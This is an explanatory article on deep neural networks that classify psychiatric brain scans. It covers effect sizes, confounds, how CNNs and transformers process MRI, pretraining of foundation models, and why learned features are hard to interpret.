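# Deep Learning on Brain Scans in Psychiatry and the Problem of Interpreting What the Networks Learn

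## What a brain scan can say about a psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatric neuroimaging is the study of mental disorders through images of the living brain. For about fifty years, researchers have compared people who have a diagnosis, such as schizophrenia, depression or autism, with people without a diagnosis, called controls. More recently, many have trained deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a great many numbers, to sort magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans into patients and controls. They hope to find a biomarker, an objectively measurable biological characteristic that indicates a disease or its course, as haemoglobin A1C in the blood does for diabetes. A network that sorts scans well may rely on such a characteristic, but it may instead rely on a difference between two scanners. The features it learned have no names, so researchers can't tell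 which it uses simply by looking at them.

### What the scans measure

An MRI scanner surrounds the head with a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the faint signal that hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water, emit in response. The signal fades faster in some tissues than in others, which gives the image its contrast. Structural MRI (sMRI) images anatomy in voxels, three-dimensional pixels about a millimetre on a side, and one brain fills more than a million of them. A voxel's brightness distinguishes grey matter (where the cell bodies of neurons lie) from white matter (the wiring between them) and from fluid. Software can then trace the borders between these tissues and measure features such as the volume of the hippocampus, a structure that memory depends on, or the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. *More Alike Than Different* (Winter, Leenings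 and colleagues, 2021), which compared depressed and healthy people, used a standard program to reduce each person's structural scan to 166 such measurements.

Functional MRI (fMRI) takes an image of the whole brain every few seconds. When neurons in a region work harder, fresh blood flows in, and oxygen-rich blood has different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood. The signal therefore tracks neural activity indirectly and lags behind it by several seconds. Some studies give volunteers a task in the scanner, while others ask them to lie still. Winter and colleagues recorded 237 images from each resting volunteer, divided the cortex into 100 regions, and correlated the signal of every region with that of every other. The resulting table of correlations, covering 4,950 pairs of regions, is the person's functional connectivity. A high value means that two signals rise and fall together,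 but it does not establish that a nerve pathway joins the regions or that one drives the other.

Both techniques are coarse compared with what they are meant to study. *Why doesn’t neuroimaging work in Psychiatry?* (McCutcheon, Jauhar and Pillinger, 2025) points out that no method can record single neurons across the whole living human brain, and that no one can ethically sample living cortex at scale.

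### Diagnosis by symptoms

Psychiatrists diagnose patients by asking about their symptoms and observing them. Most researchers follow the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists nearly 300 conditions, according to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*. Major depression, for example, requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The other symptoms include poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of death. A doctor may order a blood test to rule out another illness, but no test confirms the depression itself.

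In *Statement by David Kupfer, MD* (2013), the psychiatrist who chaired the task force for the current edition of the DSM said that the profession had anticipated biological markers since the 1970s, and added, "We’re still waiting." In Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a member of the committee planning the next edition wrote that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker, apart from the proteins that doctors use to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) still proposes to give biomarkers a separate place in patient assessment, and lists brain imaging among the sources of promising evidence.

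Because psychiatric diagnoses are based on symptoms, the diagnostic labels used to train a network come from interviews. *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders* (Sowerby, Landsteiner and colleagues, 2026) mapped 441 studies that used brain imaging or recordings of the brain's electrical activity, about two thirds of them concerned with diagnosis. The diagnostic studies used structured interviews and symptom scales as their standard. A network that scored 100 percent against that standard would agree perfectly with the interviewers, including wherever they were mistaken. Sowerby and colleagues concluded that clinical use is probably premature.

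### Why a real group difference can fail for one person

McCutcheon and colleagues trace the field's early success to 1976, when Eve Johnstone and colleagues used computed tomography, an X-ray technique, to show that the brain's fluid-filled cavities were larger in eighteen people with schizophrenia than in eight controls. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) describes how, by the mid-1990s, researchers could compare patients with controls across the whole brain at once. They aligned all the scans to a common template and ran a separate statistical test at every voxel for a difference between the patient and control averages, which produced a map of where the groups differed.

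Such a map describes group averages, but a doctor has to assess a single patient. Suppose that the thickness of some patch of cortex follows a bell curve among controls, and that patients follow a curve of the same width with a slightly lower average. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the curves' width. If *d* = 0.3, the curves overlap by 88 percent, and about 38 percent of patients have a thicker cortex there than the average control.

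A classifier could use this one number to assign each person to the patient or control group. Its accuracy is the share of people it assigns correctly. With equal numbers of patients and controls, the best cutoff is halfway between the two group averages and gives 56 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Researchers also report sensitivity, the share of patients the classifier identifies, and specificity, the share of controls it correctly clears. Both are 56 percent at this cutoff. Accuracy can mislead when the groups are unequal, since a rule that calls everybody healthy is 90 percent accurate in a sample with 90 percent controls. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the cutoff, and for *d*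 = 0.3 it is 0.58.

A larger study does not raise the 56 percent accuracy. With 1,000 people in each group, a measured difference of 0.3 standard deviations is almost seven standard errors from zero, far more than chance could plausibly produce. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows because it describes how precisely the researchers know the two averages. Accuracy depends instead on how widely individuals vary around those averages, which a larger sample does not change.

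Differences of this size are normal in psychiatry. The ENIGMA consortium pools scans from research groups around the world, and its review *ENIGMA MDD* gives the largest differences in cortical thickness as about 0.5 for schizophrenia, 0.3 for bipolar disorder and 0.15 for depression. For comparison, Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, calculated that a single measure needs a *d* of 1.66 to reach 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, a level that many consider acceptable for diagnosis. The same arithmetic as above gives:

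| Cohen's *d* | Example | Overlap of the curves | Best accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Cortical thickness, depression | 94% | 53% | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | Cortical thickness, bipolar disorder | 88% | 56% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | Cortical thickness, schizophrenia | 80% | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1.66 | Threshold for diagnostic use | 41% | 80% | 0.88 |

Results from real scans are consistent with the arithmetic. In the final version of their depression study, *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder*, Winter, Leenings and colleagues compared 861 patients with 948 controls, using the single measure from each type of scan that differed most between the groups. Choosing measures this way makes scans look more informative, yet the groups still overlapped by 87 to 95 percent, and classifying people as patients or controls by these measures was 54 to 56 percent accurate.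 In the earlier version of the study, a questionnaire about childhood maltreatment alone reached about 71 percent.

### Many weak measures at once

Winter and colleagues tested one measure at a time, but several weak measures may together separate the groups even if none does so alone, as Loth and colleagues also concede. If *k* measures are statistically independent and each has the same standardised difference *d*, their best weighted sum has a standardised difference of *d*√*k*. Thirty-one independent measures with *d* = 0.3 would be enough to exceed 1.66.

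Brain measures are correlated, though. People with a thick cortex in one place tend to have a thick cortex elsewhere. If every pair of measures correlates at *r* and all of them shift by *d* in the same direction, the combined difference is *d*√(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)), which cannot exceed *d*/√*r* however many measures one adds. With *d* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.3, the limit is 0.55, which corresponds to 61 percent accuracy. Whether many voxels together can do much better than one therefore depends on how the disorder's effects are arranged across the brain, and can be determined only from data.

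From the early 2000s, researchers used machine learning to look for the answer. *Deep learning for small and big data in psychiatry* (Koppe, Meyer-Lindenberg and Durstewitz, 2020) contrasts this approach with hypothesis testing, in which researchers estimate a quantity in a sample, such as a difference in means, and test whether it holds in the population. Machine learning is used to predict the outcome for a person who was not in the data used to train the model. Researchers give an algorithm a training set of people's measurements and known diagnoses, and the algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters to minimise its errors on that set. Because a flexible enough classifier can get every training case right by memorising individual quirks, researchers judge it on a test set held back from training.

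Because scans are expensive and samples small, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a single split into training and test sets. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the participants into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The average of the five scores estimates how well the method would do on new people similar to the participants.

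An accuracy estimate is valid only if no information about the test participants is used in training. In a dataset of 100 people with 100,000 voxels of random noise each, about 100 voxels will differ between patients and controls at the one-in-a-thousand level by chance. A researcher who selects those voxels using all 100 people and then cross-validates will get an excellent score from noise. Even a valid estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. A classifier whose true accuracy is 60 percent will usually score between 46 and 74 percent on a test set of 50 people. Of the 441 studies that Sowerby and colleagues mapped, 263 had fewer than 100 participants in total.

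### From named measures to learned features

The first classifiers made predictions from features, which are measurements that researchers had to choose beforehand. Smucny, Shi and Davidson (2022), in *Deep Learning in Neuroimaging*, count the need to choose features among the main limits of those methods. The usual choices were grey matter volume, hippocampal size, cortical thickness and the correlations between brain regions. If a disorder appears only in something that nobody thought to measure, perhaps a fine texture in the grey matter, a classifier built on those features will miss it. Using raw voxels instead did not solve this, because the performance of the older methods tends to drop sharply on raw data, as Rahman and colleagues note.

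Deep networks offered a way around this. They take a scan with little preprocessing and learn their own features from it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the scan into a new list of numbers, called activations, which together form the network's representation of the scan. Training adjusts these activations until those in the last layer separate patients from controls. Koppe and colleagues illustrate this with the standard example of face photographs, where early layers respond to edges, later ones to eyes and noses, and the last to whole faces, without anyone specifying these features in advance.

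The face example is more reassuring than it should be. People can name what the layers respond to because they already know the parts of a face. No one has equivalent terms for describing the brain in depression, which is a large part of the reason for training the network.

Hippocampal volume means the same thing in every laboratory. A pathologist can measure it after death, a geneticist can look for variants that influence it, and another team can check whether it shrinks before or after an illness begins. None of this is possible with the 212th activation in a network's fourth layer, which has a meaning only inside that network. A second network trained on the same scans from a different random start will generally have something else in that position. Even a strong result from a deep network is therefore at first a result about the network, whereas a weak result from the older methods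 was still about the hippocampus.

### The five premises

Researchers usually try to recover the biology afterwards. They train a classifier, report its accuracy, and then compute an attribution map, an image that scores each voxel by its supposed importance to the prediction. If the map lights up the hippocampus, they write that the hippocampus is involved in the disorder. That conclusion needs five premises:

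1. The classifier works on new people.
2. It works because of the disorder and not because of a confound, a variable that differs between patients and controls without being the disorder.
3. The explanation shows what the model used.
4. What the model used is itself associated with the diagnosis.
5. That association reflects the biology of the disorder.

A clinic that just wants a prediction needs only premises 1 and 2, but a claim about the brain needs all five. Evidence for one premise is seldom evidence for the next. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 33 percent sure of all five.

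How hard Premise 1 is to satisfy depends on who the "new people" are. They may be other volunteers from the same hospital or patients from a hospital that played no part in training. The second group provides a much harder test, called external validation.

Passing the easier test is weak evidence for premise 2, because new volunteers from the same hospital bring the same confounds. Even ordinary confounds can be large enough to matter. According to *Effects of weather and season on human brain volume*, depressed people differ from controls in hippocampal volume by a *d* of 0.144, while in one sample the measured volume of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, differed between March and August by about 0.21. If a hospital scanned its patients in spring and its controls in summer, the season would help a network tell the groups apart more than depression would. A confound that a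 model uses in this way is called a shortcut.

The doubt about premise 3 concerns the map meant to explain the classifier's output, rather than the classifier. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used, and plausible if it agrees with what experts expect. Experts expect the hippocampus to be involved, so a map that highlights it is plausible even if the model relied on something else. A reader may therefore find the map convincing because it matches the textbooks.

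Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, although it may seem to. Suppose one feature carries a trace of the disorder mixed with scanner noise, and another carries only the same noise. A good classifier will subtract the second from the first to remove the noise. A faithful explanation will then show that the classifier uses the second feature, even though that feature, which statisticians call a suppressor, does not differ between patients and controls.

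A brain feature may differ in patients for reasons other than the disorder's own mechanism, which is where premise 5 becomes relevant. McCutcheon and colleagues list social adversity, trauma, poor sleep, drug use and past medication among the things that alter brain measures and are associated with psychiatric illness. An altered brain region could be a cause of the illness, a consequence of living with it, or an effect of earlier hardship. And since interviewers group people by symptoms, one label may cover several conditions with different biology, in which case the disorder would have no single effect on the brain for a network to find.

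## How a deep network turns a scan into a prediction

A trained network is a fixed calculation that takes the brightness of every voxel in a scan and outputs a probability that the person has the diagnosis. Each step is simple, and following the steps shows where the unnamed features come from.

### From voxels to a probability

A structural scan resampled to 96 × 96 × 96 voxels contains 884,736 numbers. In a fully connected layer, the simplest design, each unit multiplies the brightness of every voxel by a separate weight and adds up the products. Training adjusts these weights. A layer of 32 units has about 28 million of them, far more than a study of a few hundred people can determine.

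A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies small filters to the scan, typically cubes of 3 × 3 × 3 weights. The network places the cube over a voxel and its 26 neighbours, multiplies each brightness by the matching weight, and adds the 27 products and a constant (the bias). It writes the result at that position in a new image, the feature map, then moves the cube one voxel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights and bias. A filter therefore has 28 parameters however large the scan is, and 32 filters have 896.

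Suppose a filter has nine weights of −1 on its left face, nine of 0 in the middle and nine of +1 on its right face. Inside uniform tissue the products cancel and the result is 0. Where grey matter of brightness 0.4 lies to the left of white matter of brightness 0.7, the result is 9 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 2.7. The feature map is therefore bright wherever grey matter changes to white matter from left to right. In a real network, the weights start as random numbers, and training may or may not turn them into a recognisable edge detector.

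The network then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed rule, to every value in the map. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so a border that runs the other way, with a result of −2.7, disappears from the map. Without this step, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Max pooling then shrinks each map by dividing it into blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 values and keeping the largest value from each block, which halves the side from 96 to 48. The next layer applies its own filters to all 32 maps at once, so it can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Five rounds of filtering and pooling take the side from 96 to 48, 24, 12, 6 and 3. A value in the first feature map depends on a cube of the scan 3 voxels across, while a value in the last grid depends on a cube up to 94 voxels across, nearly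 the whole head.

If the fifth round has 256 filters, it produces 256 maps of 3 × 3 × 3 values. The network averages the 27 values in each map and passes the 256 averages to the final layer, which multiplies each by a weight and adds the products to get a score *s*. The formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 0.8 gives 0.69.

That probability depends on the mix of people in the training set. Suppose half of them were patients, and the network's probabilities are accurate for that mix. In a clinic where 5 percent of people have the disorder, the same scan should get a probability of about 10 percent instead of 69 percent.

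During training, a loss function measures how wrong each probability is. The standard loss is −log *p* for a patient and −log(1 − *p*) for a control, so an output of 0.69 gives a loss of 0.37 if the person is a patient and 1.17 if not. Backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. The training program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

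In *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020) built a network of this kind to estimate people's ages. Five rounds shrink a scan of 160 × 192 × 160 voxels to a grid of 5 × 6 × 5, and the final layer gives a probability for each of 40 one-year age bands. The network has about 3 million parameters. After training on 12,949 people, its average error was 2.14 years, compared with 2.32 years for ResNet-50, a standard design with 46 million parameters. Of all the designs tested, the small network had the largest error on its training scans but the smallest on new ones, which suggests that the bigger networks had memorised more of the training data.

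The same design distinguished men from women with 99.5 percent accuracy, even though the researchers had first scaled every brain to the same overall size. Scaling removed the most obvious clue, and the accuracy doesn't show what the network used instead.

### What convolution assumes

A CNN needs few weights because its design assumes that useful patterns in an image are local and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. The first assumption lets each filter cover only neighbouring voxels, and the second lets one filter serve the whole image. Both assumptions suit photographs, where a cat's ear takes up a small part of the picture and is an ear in any corner.

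Brain scans are different because researchers normally align them to a template, a standard brain such as MNI152, before training. After alignment, a given voxel falls in roughly the same structure in everyone, so its position is a good guide to how bright it should be. The same cortical thickness may be normal in one region and abnormal in another, yet a filter shared across locations responds identically to both. Older voxel-by-voxel statistics avoided this problem by analyzing each location separately.

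The network can recover some of the lost information about position, because its later layers combine large stretches of anatomy, which are usually enough to tell the front of the brain from the back. But the final averaging step blurs position again. A network that kept the 27 positions of the last grid separate would feed 6,912 numbers to its final layer instead of 256, and would need correspondingly more patients to train.

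Shared filters can still help, because alignment is never exact. Peng and colleagues used linear alignment, which corrects the brain's position, orientation and overall size. People's cortical folds still differ, so it is useful for a filter to detect thin cortex a few voxels from its expected place. Peng and colleagues also mirrored half of their training scans from left to right, which helped the network predict age but could cause problems in psychiatry. A network trained to give a brain and its mirror image the same diagnosis learns to ignore which side an abnormality is on, so it would be a poor tool for testing whether a disorder affects one hemisphere more than the other.

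The assumption that patterns are local causes a separate difficulty when a disorder shows up as a relation between distant regions, such as the frontal and temporal lobes. A CNN can combine such regions only in its late layers, after pooling has removed the detail. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, avoid this. A vision transformer cuts the scan into patches, for example 216 cubes of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, converts each patch into a list of 768 numbers, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every patch with every other, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and updates each patch with the weighted average of information from all of them. A frontal patch can therefore use information from a temporal one from the first layer onwards. However, the transformer has to learn from data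 much of what is built into a CNN's design.

### Functional scans as input

A functional scan adds time to the three dimensions of space, so researchers have to decide how much of the recording to give the network.

The most compact input is the functional connectivity table, which holds 79,800 distinct values when researchers divide the cortex into 400 regions. A fully connected network can take these values as one long list. Running a CNN over the table as if it were a picture is harder to justify, because two rows are adjacent only because the atlas that defines the regions lists those regions next to each other.

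A graph network suits the table better. It treats each region as a node and connects pairs of regions whose signals correlate strongly. Each region starts with a list of features, often its row of the table. In each layer, the network updates a region's list by combining it with a weighted sum of its neighbours' lists, using the same weights for all regions. After several layers, it pools the regions' lists into one, which it uses to make the final prediction. Reordering the regions doesn't change the result, unless the network's input also identifies each region.

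Both approaches discard the order of events, since shuffling the images would not change a correlation over the whole recording. Sequence models keep the order. They take each region's signal over time, often cut into pieces a few seconds long, and feed it to a recurrent network, which processes the pieces one after another, or to a transformer.

At the other extreme, the network receives every voxel at every moment. In *Towards a general-purpose foundation model for fMRI analysis*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) favor this approach, arguing that averaging over regions irreversibly loses information and imposes the atlas-maker's boundaries between regions. With this approach, the input can contain up to a million voxels per image.

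Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, tried a format in between. Software can unfold the cortex and lay it flat, as a cartographer does with the globe. An fMRI recording then becomes a film of flat images, which an ordinary vision transformer can process. They trained the same kind of transformer on three formats and compared the results with a plain connectivity table that had gone through no deep network:

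| Input | Values per image | Training time | Which of 21 tasks | Which of 4 age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of 400 regions | 400 | 11 hours | 97.5% | 44.2% |
| Flat map of the cortex | 77,000 | 28 hours | 98.9% | 47.5% |
| Voxels of the cortex | 132,000 | 50 hours | 96.2% | 53.4% |
| Connectivity table | – | – | 82.4% | 45.6% |

The two right-hand columns give the accuracy of identifying what a volunteer was doing in the scanner from 16 seconds of data, and of classifying adults as older or younger. Accuracy with the connectivity table is low on the first task, as one would expect from a summary that leaves out timing. The formats did not differ reliably on psychiatric diagnoses, which are covered in the next section.

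Voxels do best at predicting age, and Lane and colleagues suggest this is because the cortex thins with age and this anatomical change may leak into the functional images. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They normally rescale each point's signal over time, which removes its fixed brightness and leaves only the fluctuations. When they trained a model without this step and a similar one applied to each image, its accuracy at identifying tasks fell from 98.8 to 16.1 percent, so it was detecting almost no brain activity. Yet it still identified volunteers' sex 79 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they included these steps. A classifier trained on fMRI can evidently do quite well without using brain activity, so a researcher who describes its features as patterns of brain activity may be describing anatomy.

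### Pretraining without diagnoses

Psychiatric samples are usually small, while general collections such as UK Biobank hold scans of tens of thousands of people. Researchers can pretrain a network on a large collection, using a task that needs no diagnosis, and then reuse it on the small clinical sample. Networks pretrained on a large scale are called foundation models.

Pretraining on unlabelled data is as old as deep learning on brain scans. In *Deep learning for neuroimaging* (2014), Sergey Plis and colleagues applied deep belief networks, an older design that first learns layer by layer from unlabelled data, to structural scans of people with schizophrenia and with Huntington's disease. Today's foundation models use other pretraining tasks and many more scans.

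One such task is to fill in missing parts of a scan. In *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*, Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (2026) cut each scan into patches of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels and hid 75 percent of them at random. One transformer, the encoder, received only the visible patches, and a second network, the decoder, was trained to reconstruct the whole scan from the encoder's output. The loss was the average squared difference in brightness. After pretraining on 69,878 scans, they discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

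To fill in a missing hippocampus, a network has to use regularities of anatomy, such as the resemblance between the two sides of the brain. To test whether a network had learned such regularities, Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the volumes of brain regions from the encoder's activations. The predictions improved as pretraining went on, although pretraining used no region labels. However, because the loss averages over voxels, large uniform structures count for more than small intricate ones. The network can also lower the loss by learning the contrast typical of a particular scanner, as well as by learning anatomy.

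Lane and colleagues pretrained their fMRI models, the CortexMAE family, the same way, on 2,058 hours of recordings from 980 young adults. Blood flow changes slowly, so a network can fill in a hidden patch by copying the same place from a moment earlier. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary masking taught their model little for this reason. Lane and colleagues hide the same 90 percent of the cortex throughout each 16-second clip, so the network has to infer activity in one place from activity elsewhere.

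Contrastive learning needs no reconstruction. In the common version, SimCLR, a program makes two randomly altered copies of each scan, for instance by cropping it or changing its brightness. The network turns every copy into a list of numbers *z*, and training pulls the two copies of one scan together while pushing copies of different scans apart. For a copy *z* whose partner is *z*₊, the loss is, up to a scaling constant,

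−log [ exp(sim(*z*, *z*₊)) / Σₜ exp(sim(*z*, *z*ₜ)) ],

where sim measures how similar two lists are, and the sum runs over all the copies in the batch with which the program compares *z*. The loss is low when *z* resembles its partner more than anything else. The network thereby learns to ignore whatever the random alterations change, and to keep whatever distinguishes one scan from another.

BrainIAC, from researchers at Mass General Brigham in Boston, is a model of this type. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformer with 12 layers that takes scans of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels and encodes each as 768 numbers. *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (Hollet, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 88 million parameters and was pretrained on 32,000 scans. Harvard Gazette's *New AI tool predicts brain age, dementia risk,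 cancer survival* (2026) gives a figure of 48,965 scans, which probably includes scans the team later used for testing.

According to the Gazette, BrainIAC beat three more specialised models across seven tasks, especially when training data were scarce. But when Hollet and colleagues froze four pretrained image models and trained one linear layer on top of each to detect a mutation in brain tumours, BrainIAC came last or near last. Simple measurements of the tumour's shape and texture did better. Training the whole network further might have narrowed the gap, but the term "foundation model" describes how researchers trained a network and does not guarantee that its representation is useful for a new question.

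Plain contrastive learning treats any two people as equally different, which is wasteful when one knows something about them. Dufumier and colleagues, in *Contrastive Learning with Continuous Proxy Meta-Data for 3D MRI Classification* (2021), used age as a guide. Barbano, Brunello and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomical foundation models for brain MRIs*, write the resulting loss as

−Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ) · log [ exp(sim(*z*, *z*ᵢ)) / Σₜ exp(sim(*z*, *z*ₜ)) ].

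The weight *w*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the age difference between the two people grows, usually along a bell curve. If the curve's width is 5 years, a 30-year-old gets a weight of 0.92 with a 32-year-old, 0.14 with a 40-year-old and practically 0 with a 60-year-old. Training therefore places scans of people of similar age close together.

Dufumier and colleagues pretrained a 3D CNN this way on about 10,000 scans of healthy people. After further training to recognise schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and Alzheimer's disease, it did better than the same network trained from scratch. Barbano and colleagues added anatomy to the weights, so that two people also count as similar if their cortical thickness, surface area and grey matter volume agree. Besides improving accuracy, guiding the network by age has the plausible benefit of making it represent people of the same age similarly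 even if they were scanned on different scanners. But it may also do this for people of the same age whose brains differ in ways that matter for psychiatry.

It is unclear which kind of pretraining is best. In *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases* (2025), Kaczmarek and colleagues found that contrastive pretraining beat masking on 44,958 structural scans. But their contrastive model was a CNN and their masked model was a transformer, so either the pretraining task or the architecture could explain the difference.

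Pretraining can also use labels other than the one of interest. Bashyam, Erus and colleagues (2026), in *GenFAR*, trained a CNN on each of 17 tasks, including age, smoking, hypertension and memory scores, and kept 512 numbers from each network. The resulting 8,704 numbers are grouped by task, but the individual numbers within each group have no labels.

Researchers can apply a pretrained network to a diagnosis in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training some or all of its parameters on patients and controls. In linear probing, they freeze the network and train only a final layer on its output. For BrainIAC, that layer has 768 weights and a bias, which can more reasonably be trained on a few hundred patients than the full network's 88 million parameters.

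### Why a coordinate has no fixed meaning

Whichever way researchers train it, a network ends up with internal numbers from which it makes its predictions, and interpretation has to start from them. Choose one layer, and suppose it has *d* units. The representation of a scan *x* at that layer is the ordered list of their activations, *h*(*x*) = (*h*₁(*x*), …, *h*_d(*x*)). In the CNN described above, the list before the final layer has 256 entries, and BrainIAC's has 768. The rest of the network has no other access to the scan, so two scans with the same representation must get the same prediction. (Networks with connections that skip the layer are an exception.)

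It is tempting to treat the entries of this list as measurements, like the columns of a spreadsheet, and ask what the 212th one measures. The trouble is that the same predictions can come from a completely different set of columns. Suppose the next layer computes *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is its table of weights and *b* its biases. Take any invertible matrix *M*, meaning a way of mixing the entries that another matrix, *M*⁻¹, can undo. Replace the representation with *h*′ = *Mh* and the weights with *W*′ = *WM*⁻¹. The layer now computes

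*W*′*h*′ + *b* = *WM*⁻¹*Mh* + *b* = *Wh* + *b*,

which is exactly what it computed before, for every possible scan.

An example with two entries shows this. Suppose *h*₁ tracks the volume of the hippocampus, *h*₂ tracks the volume of the fluid-filled ventricles, and the next layer computes 2*h*₁ − *h*₂. A second network instead stores the sum and the difference, *h*₁′ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₂′ = *h*₁ − *h*₂, and its next layer computes 0.5*h*₁′ + 1.5*h*₂′. For a scan with *h*₁ = 3 and *h*₂ = 1, the first network gives 6 − 1 = 5. The second stores 4 and 2, and gives 2 + 3 = 5. The two networks agree on every patient, but only the first has a unit that tracks the hippocampus alone. Testing their predictions therefore can't show which is "right", and training based only on predictions does not favor either.

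Some claims about a representation remain true after the mixing. If a linear model can predict hippocampal volume from *h*, another linear model can predict it equally well from *h*′, so Yu and colleagues' finding about regional volumes does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A claim that one particular unit encodes the hippocampus does depend on it, as does a ranking of units by the size of their weights. Distances between patients also depend on it, because a mixing matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. Researchers who cluster patients by their distance in a network's representation to look for subtypes of a disorder are therefore relying on distances that the predictions alone don't determine.

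A network's architecture limits, sometimes greatly, how its units can be transformed without changing what it computes. The strongest restriction comes from a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, like ReLU. Suppose two scans give a pair of units the values (1, −1) and (0, −2). ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 0), which are still different. If the network first mixes the values into sums and differences, it gets (0, 2) and (−2, 2). ReLU turns both into (0, 2), so no later layer can separate the two scans. Mixing units before a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. In general, the only transformations that always preserve the computation are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive constant, provided the next layer reverses the change.

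A nonlinearity of this kind makes training somewhat more likely to align useful features with individual units, so these units are reasonable places to look for meaning, though any one of them may not represent anything we can name. The 768 numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer are less promising. Its layers mostly read and write these numbers through linear operations, so the numbers could be transformed, and the layers adjusted to match, with little effect on the output. A normalisation step limits such transformations roughly to rotations, and common training algorithms, which adjust each parameter at its own rate, may slightly favour some coordinates. Nerrise and colleagues call BrainIAC's representations entangled and try to rewrite them with a sparse autoencoder, which a later section examines.

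Even when a unit is meaningful, retraining the network from different random weights changes what that unit detects, because the starting weights determine which of 256 interchangeable filters detects a given pattern. The retrained network may also learn different patterns. Many features of the brain change together, so one network may rely on the texture near the ventricles and another on the size of the ventricles, with similar accuracy. To claim that a unit reflects something about a disorder, a researcher would need at least to show that a matching unit, or combination of units, appears again after retraining.

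### Whether different networks learn the same thing

Networks whose units differ might still measure the same thing overall. Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, tested this for networks that predict age. They use "concept of brain age" to mean the set of ageing effects a network relies on, such as larger ventricles or a shrunken hippocampus, and how it weights them to produce one number. Since several of these effects track age, two networks could be equally accurate while relying on different ones. That would matter for patients, because a network that relied on the hippocampus would estimate more brain ageing in some illnesses than in others.

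Researchers compared three designs on scans from UK Biobank: a ResNet-50 CNN, a plain vision transformer (sViT), and a Swin transformer, which mainly compares neighbouring patches and so restores some of a CNN's assumptions. They trained each design six times from different random starts, using scans from 27,538 people without psychiatric or neurological diagnoses. On held-out healthy people, the CNN's age predictions were off by 2.66 years on average, the Swin transformer's by 2.67 and the plain transformer's by 3.02. The plain transformer, which has the fewest built-in assumptions, did worst even with this many scans, though different training settings might have helped it.

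Siegel and colleagues compared the networks' predictions rather than their internal features, because they considered the available methods for comparing features unreliable. Predicted ages correlated at 0.94 between the CNN and the Swin transformer, and at 0.91 between the plain transformer and each of the other two. Retraining the same design gave correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They then calculated the brain age gap, predicted age minus actual age, for people with six conditions, including bipolar disorder, psychotic disorders and alcohol use disorder. All three designs gave patients higher gaps than matched controls, by amounts within one standard error of each other. The gaps were also similarly related to blood pressure, grip strength, reaction time and other measures of health. They concluded that there was no sign that the designs had learned different concepts.

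The correlations between the networks' predictions are high partly because each network's predictions correlate at about 0.9 with true age. Even if two such networks had unrelated errors, their predictions would still correlate at about 0.81. After controlling for true age, the predictions of the CNN and the Swin transformer correlate at roughly 0.7, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for two training runs of the same design. The networks share most of their errors, which is evidence that they use overlapping information, but the architectures may still differ somewhat in what they use.

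The comparison of patients is also less sensitive than one might expect from the number of scans. There were 1,172 matched controls across the six conditions, or about 195 for each if they were evenly spread. With groups of that size, the standard error of Cohen's *d* is about 0.1, so designs whose effect sizes for a disorder differed by 0.1 would still have counted as agreeing. The largest difference in cortical thickness that ENIGMA reports for depression is a *d* of 0.15.

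Networks that make similar predictions can have quite different internal units, as Siegel and colleagues recognise when they distinguish a concept of brain age from the features that express it. One network might detect a shrinking hippocampus by its volume and another by its brightness. Networks do not always make similar predictions, however. Siegel and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberately restricting a model's flexibility made it worse at predicting age but better at separating patients from controls, which suggests that it had learned a different concept.

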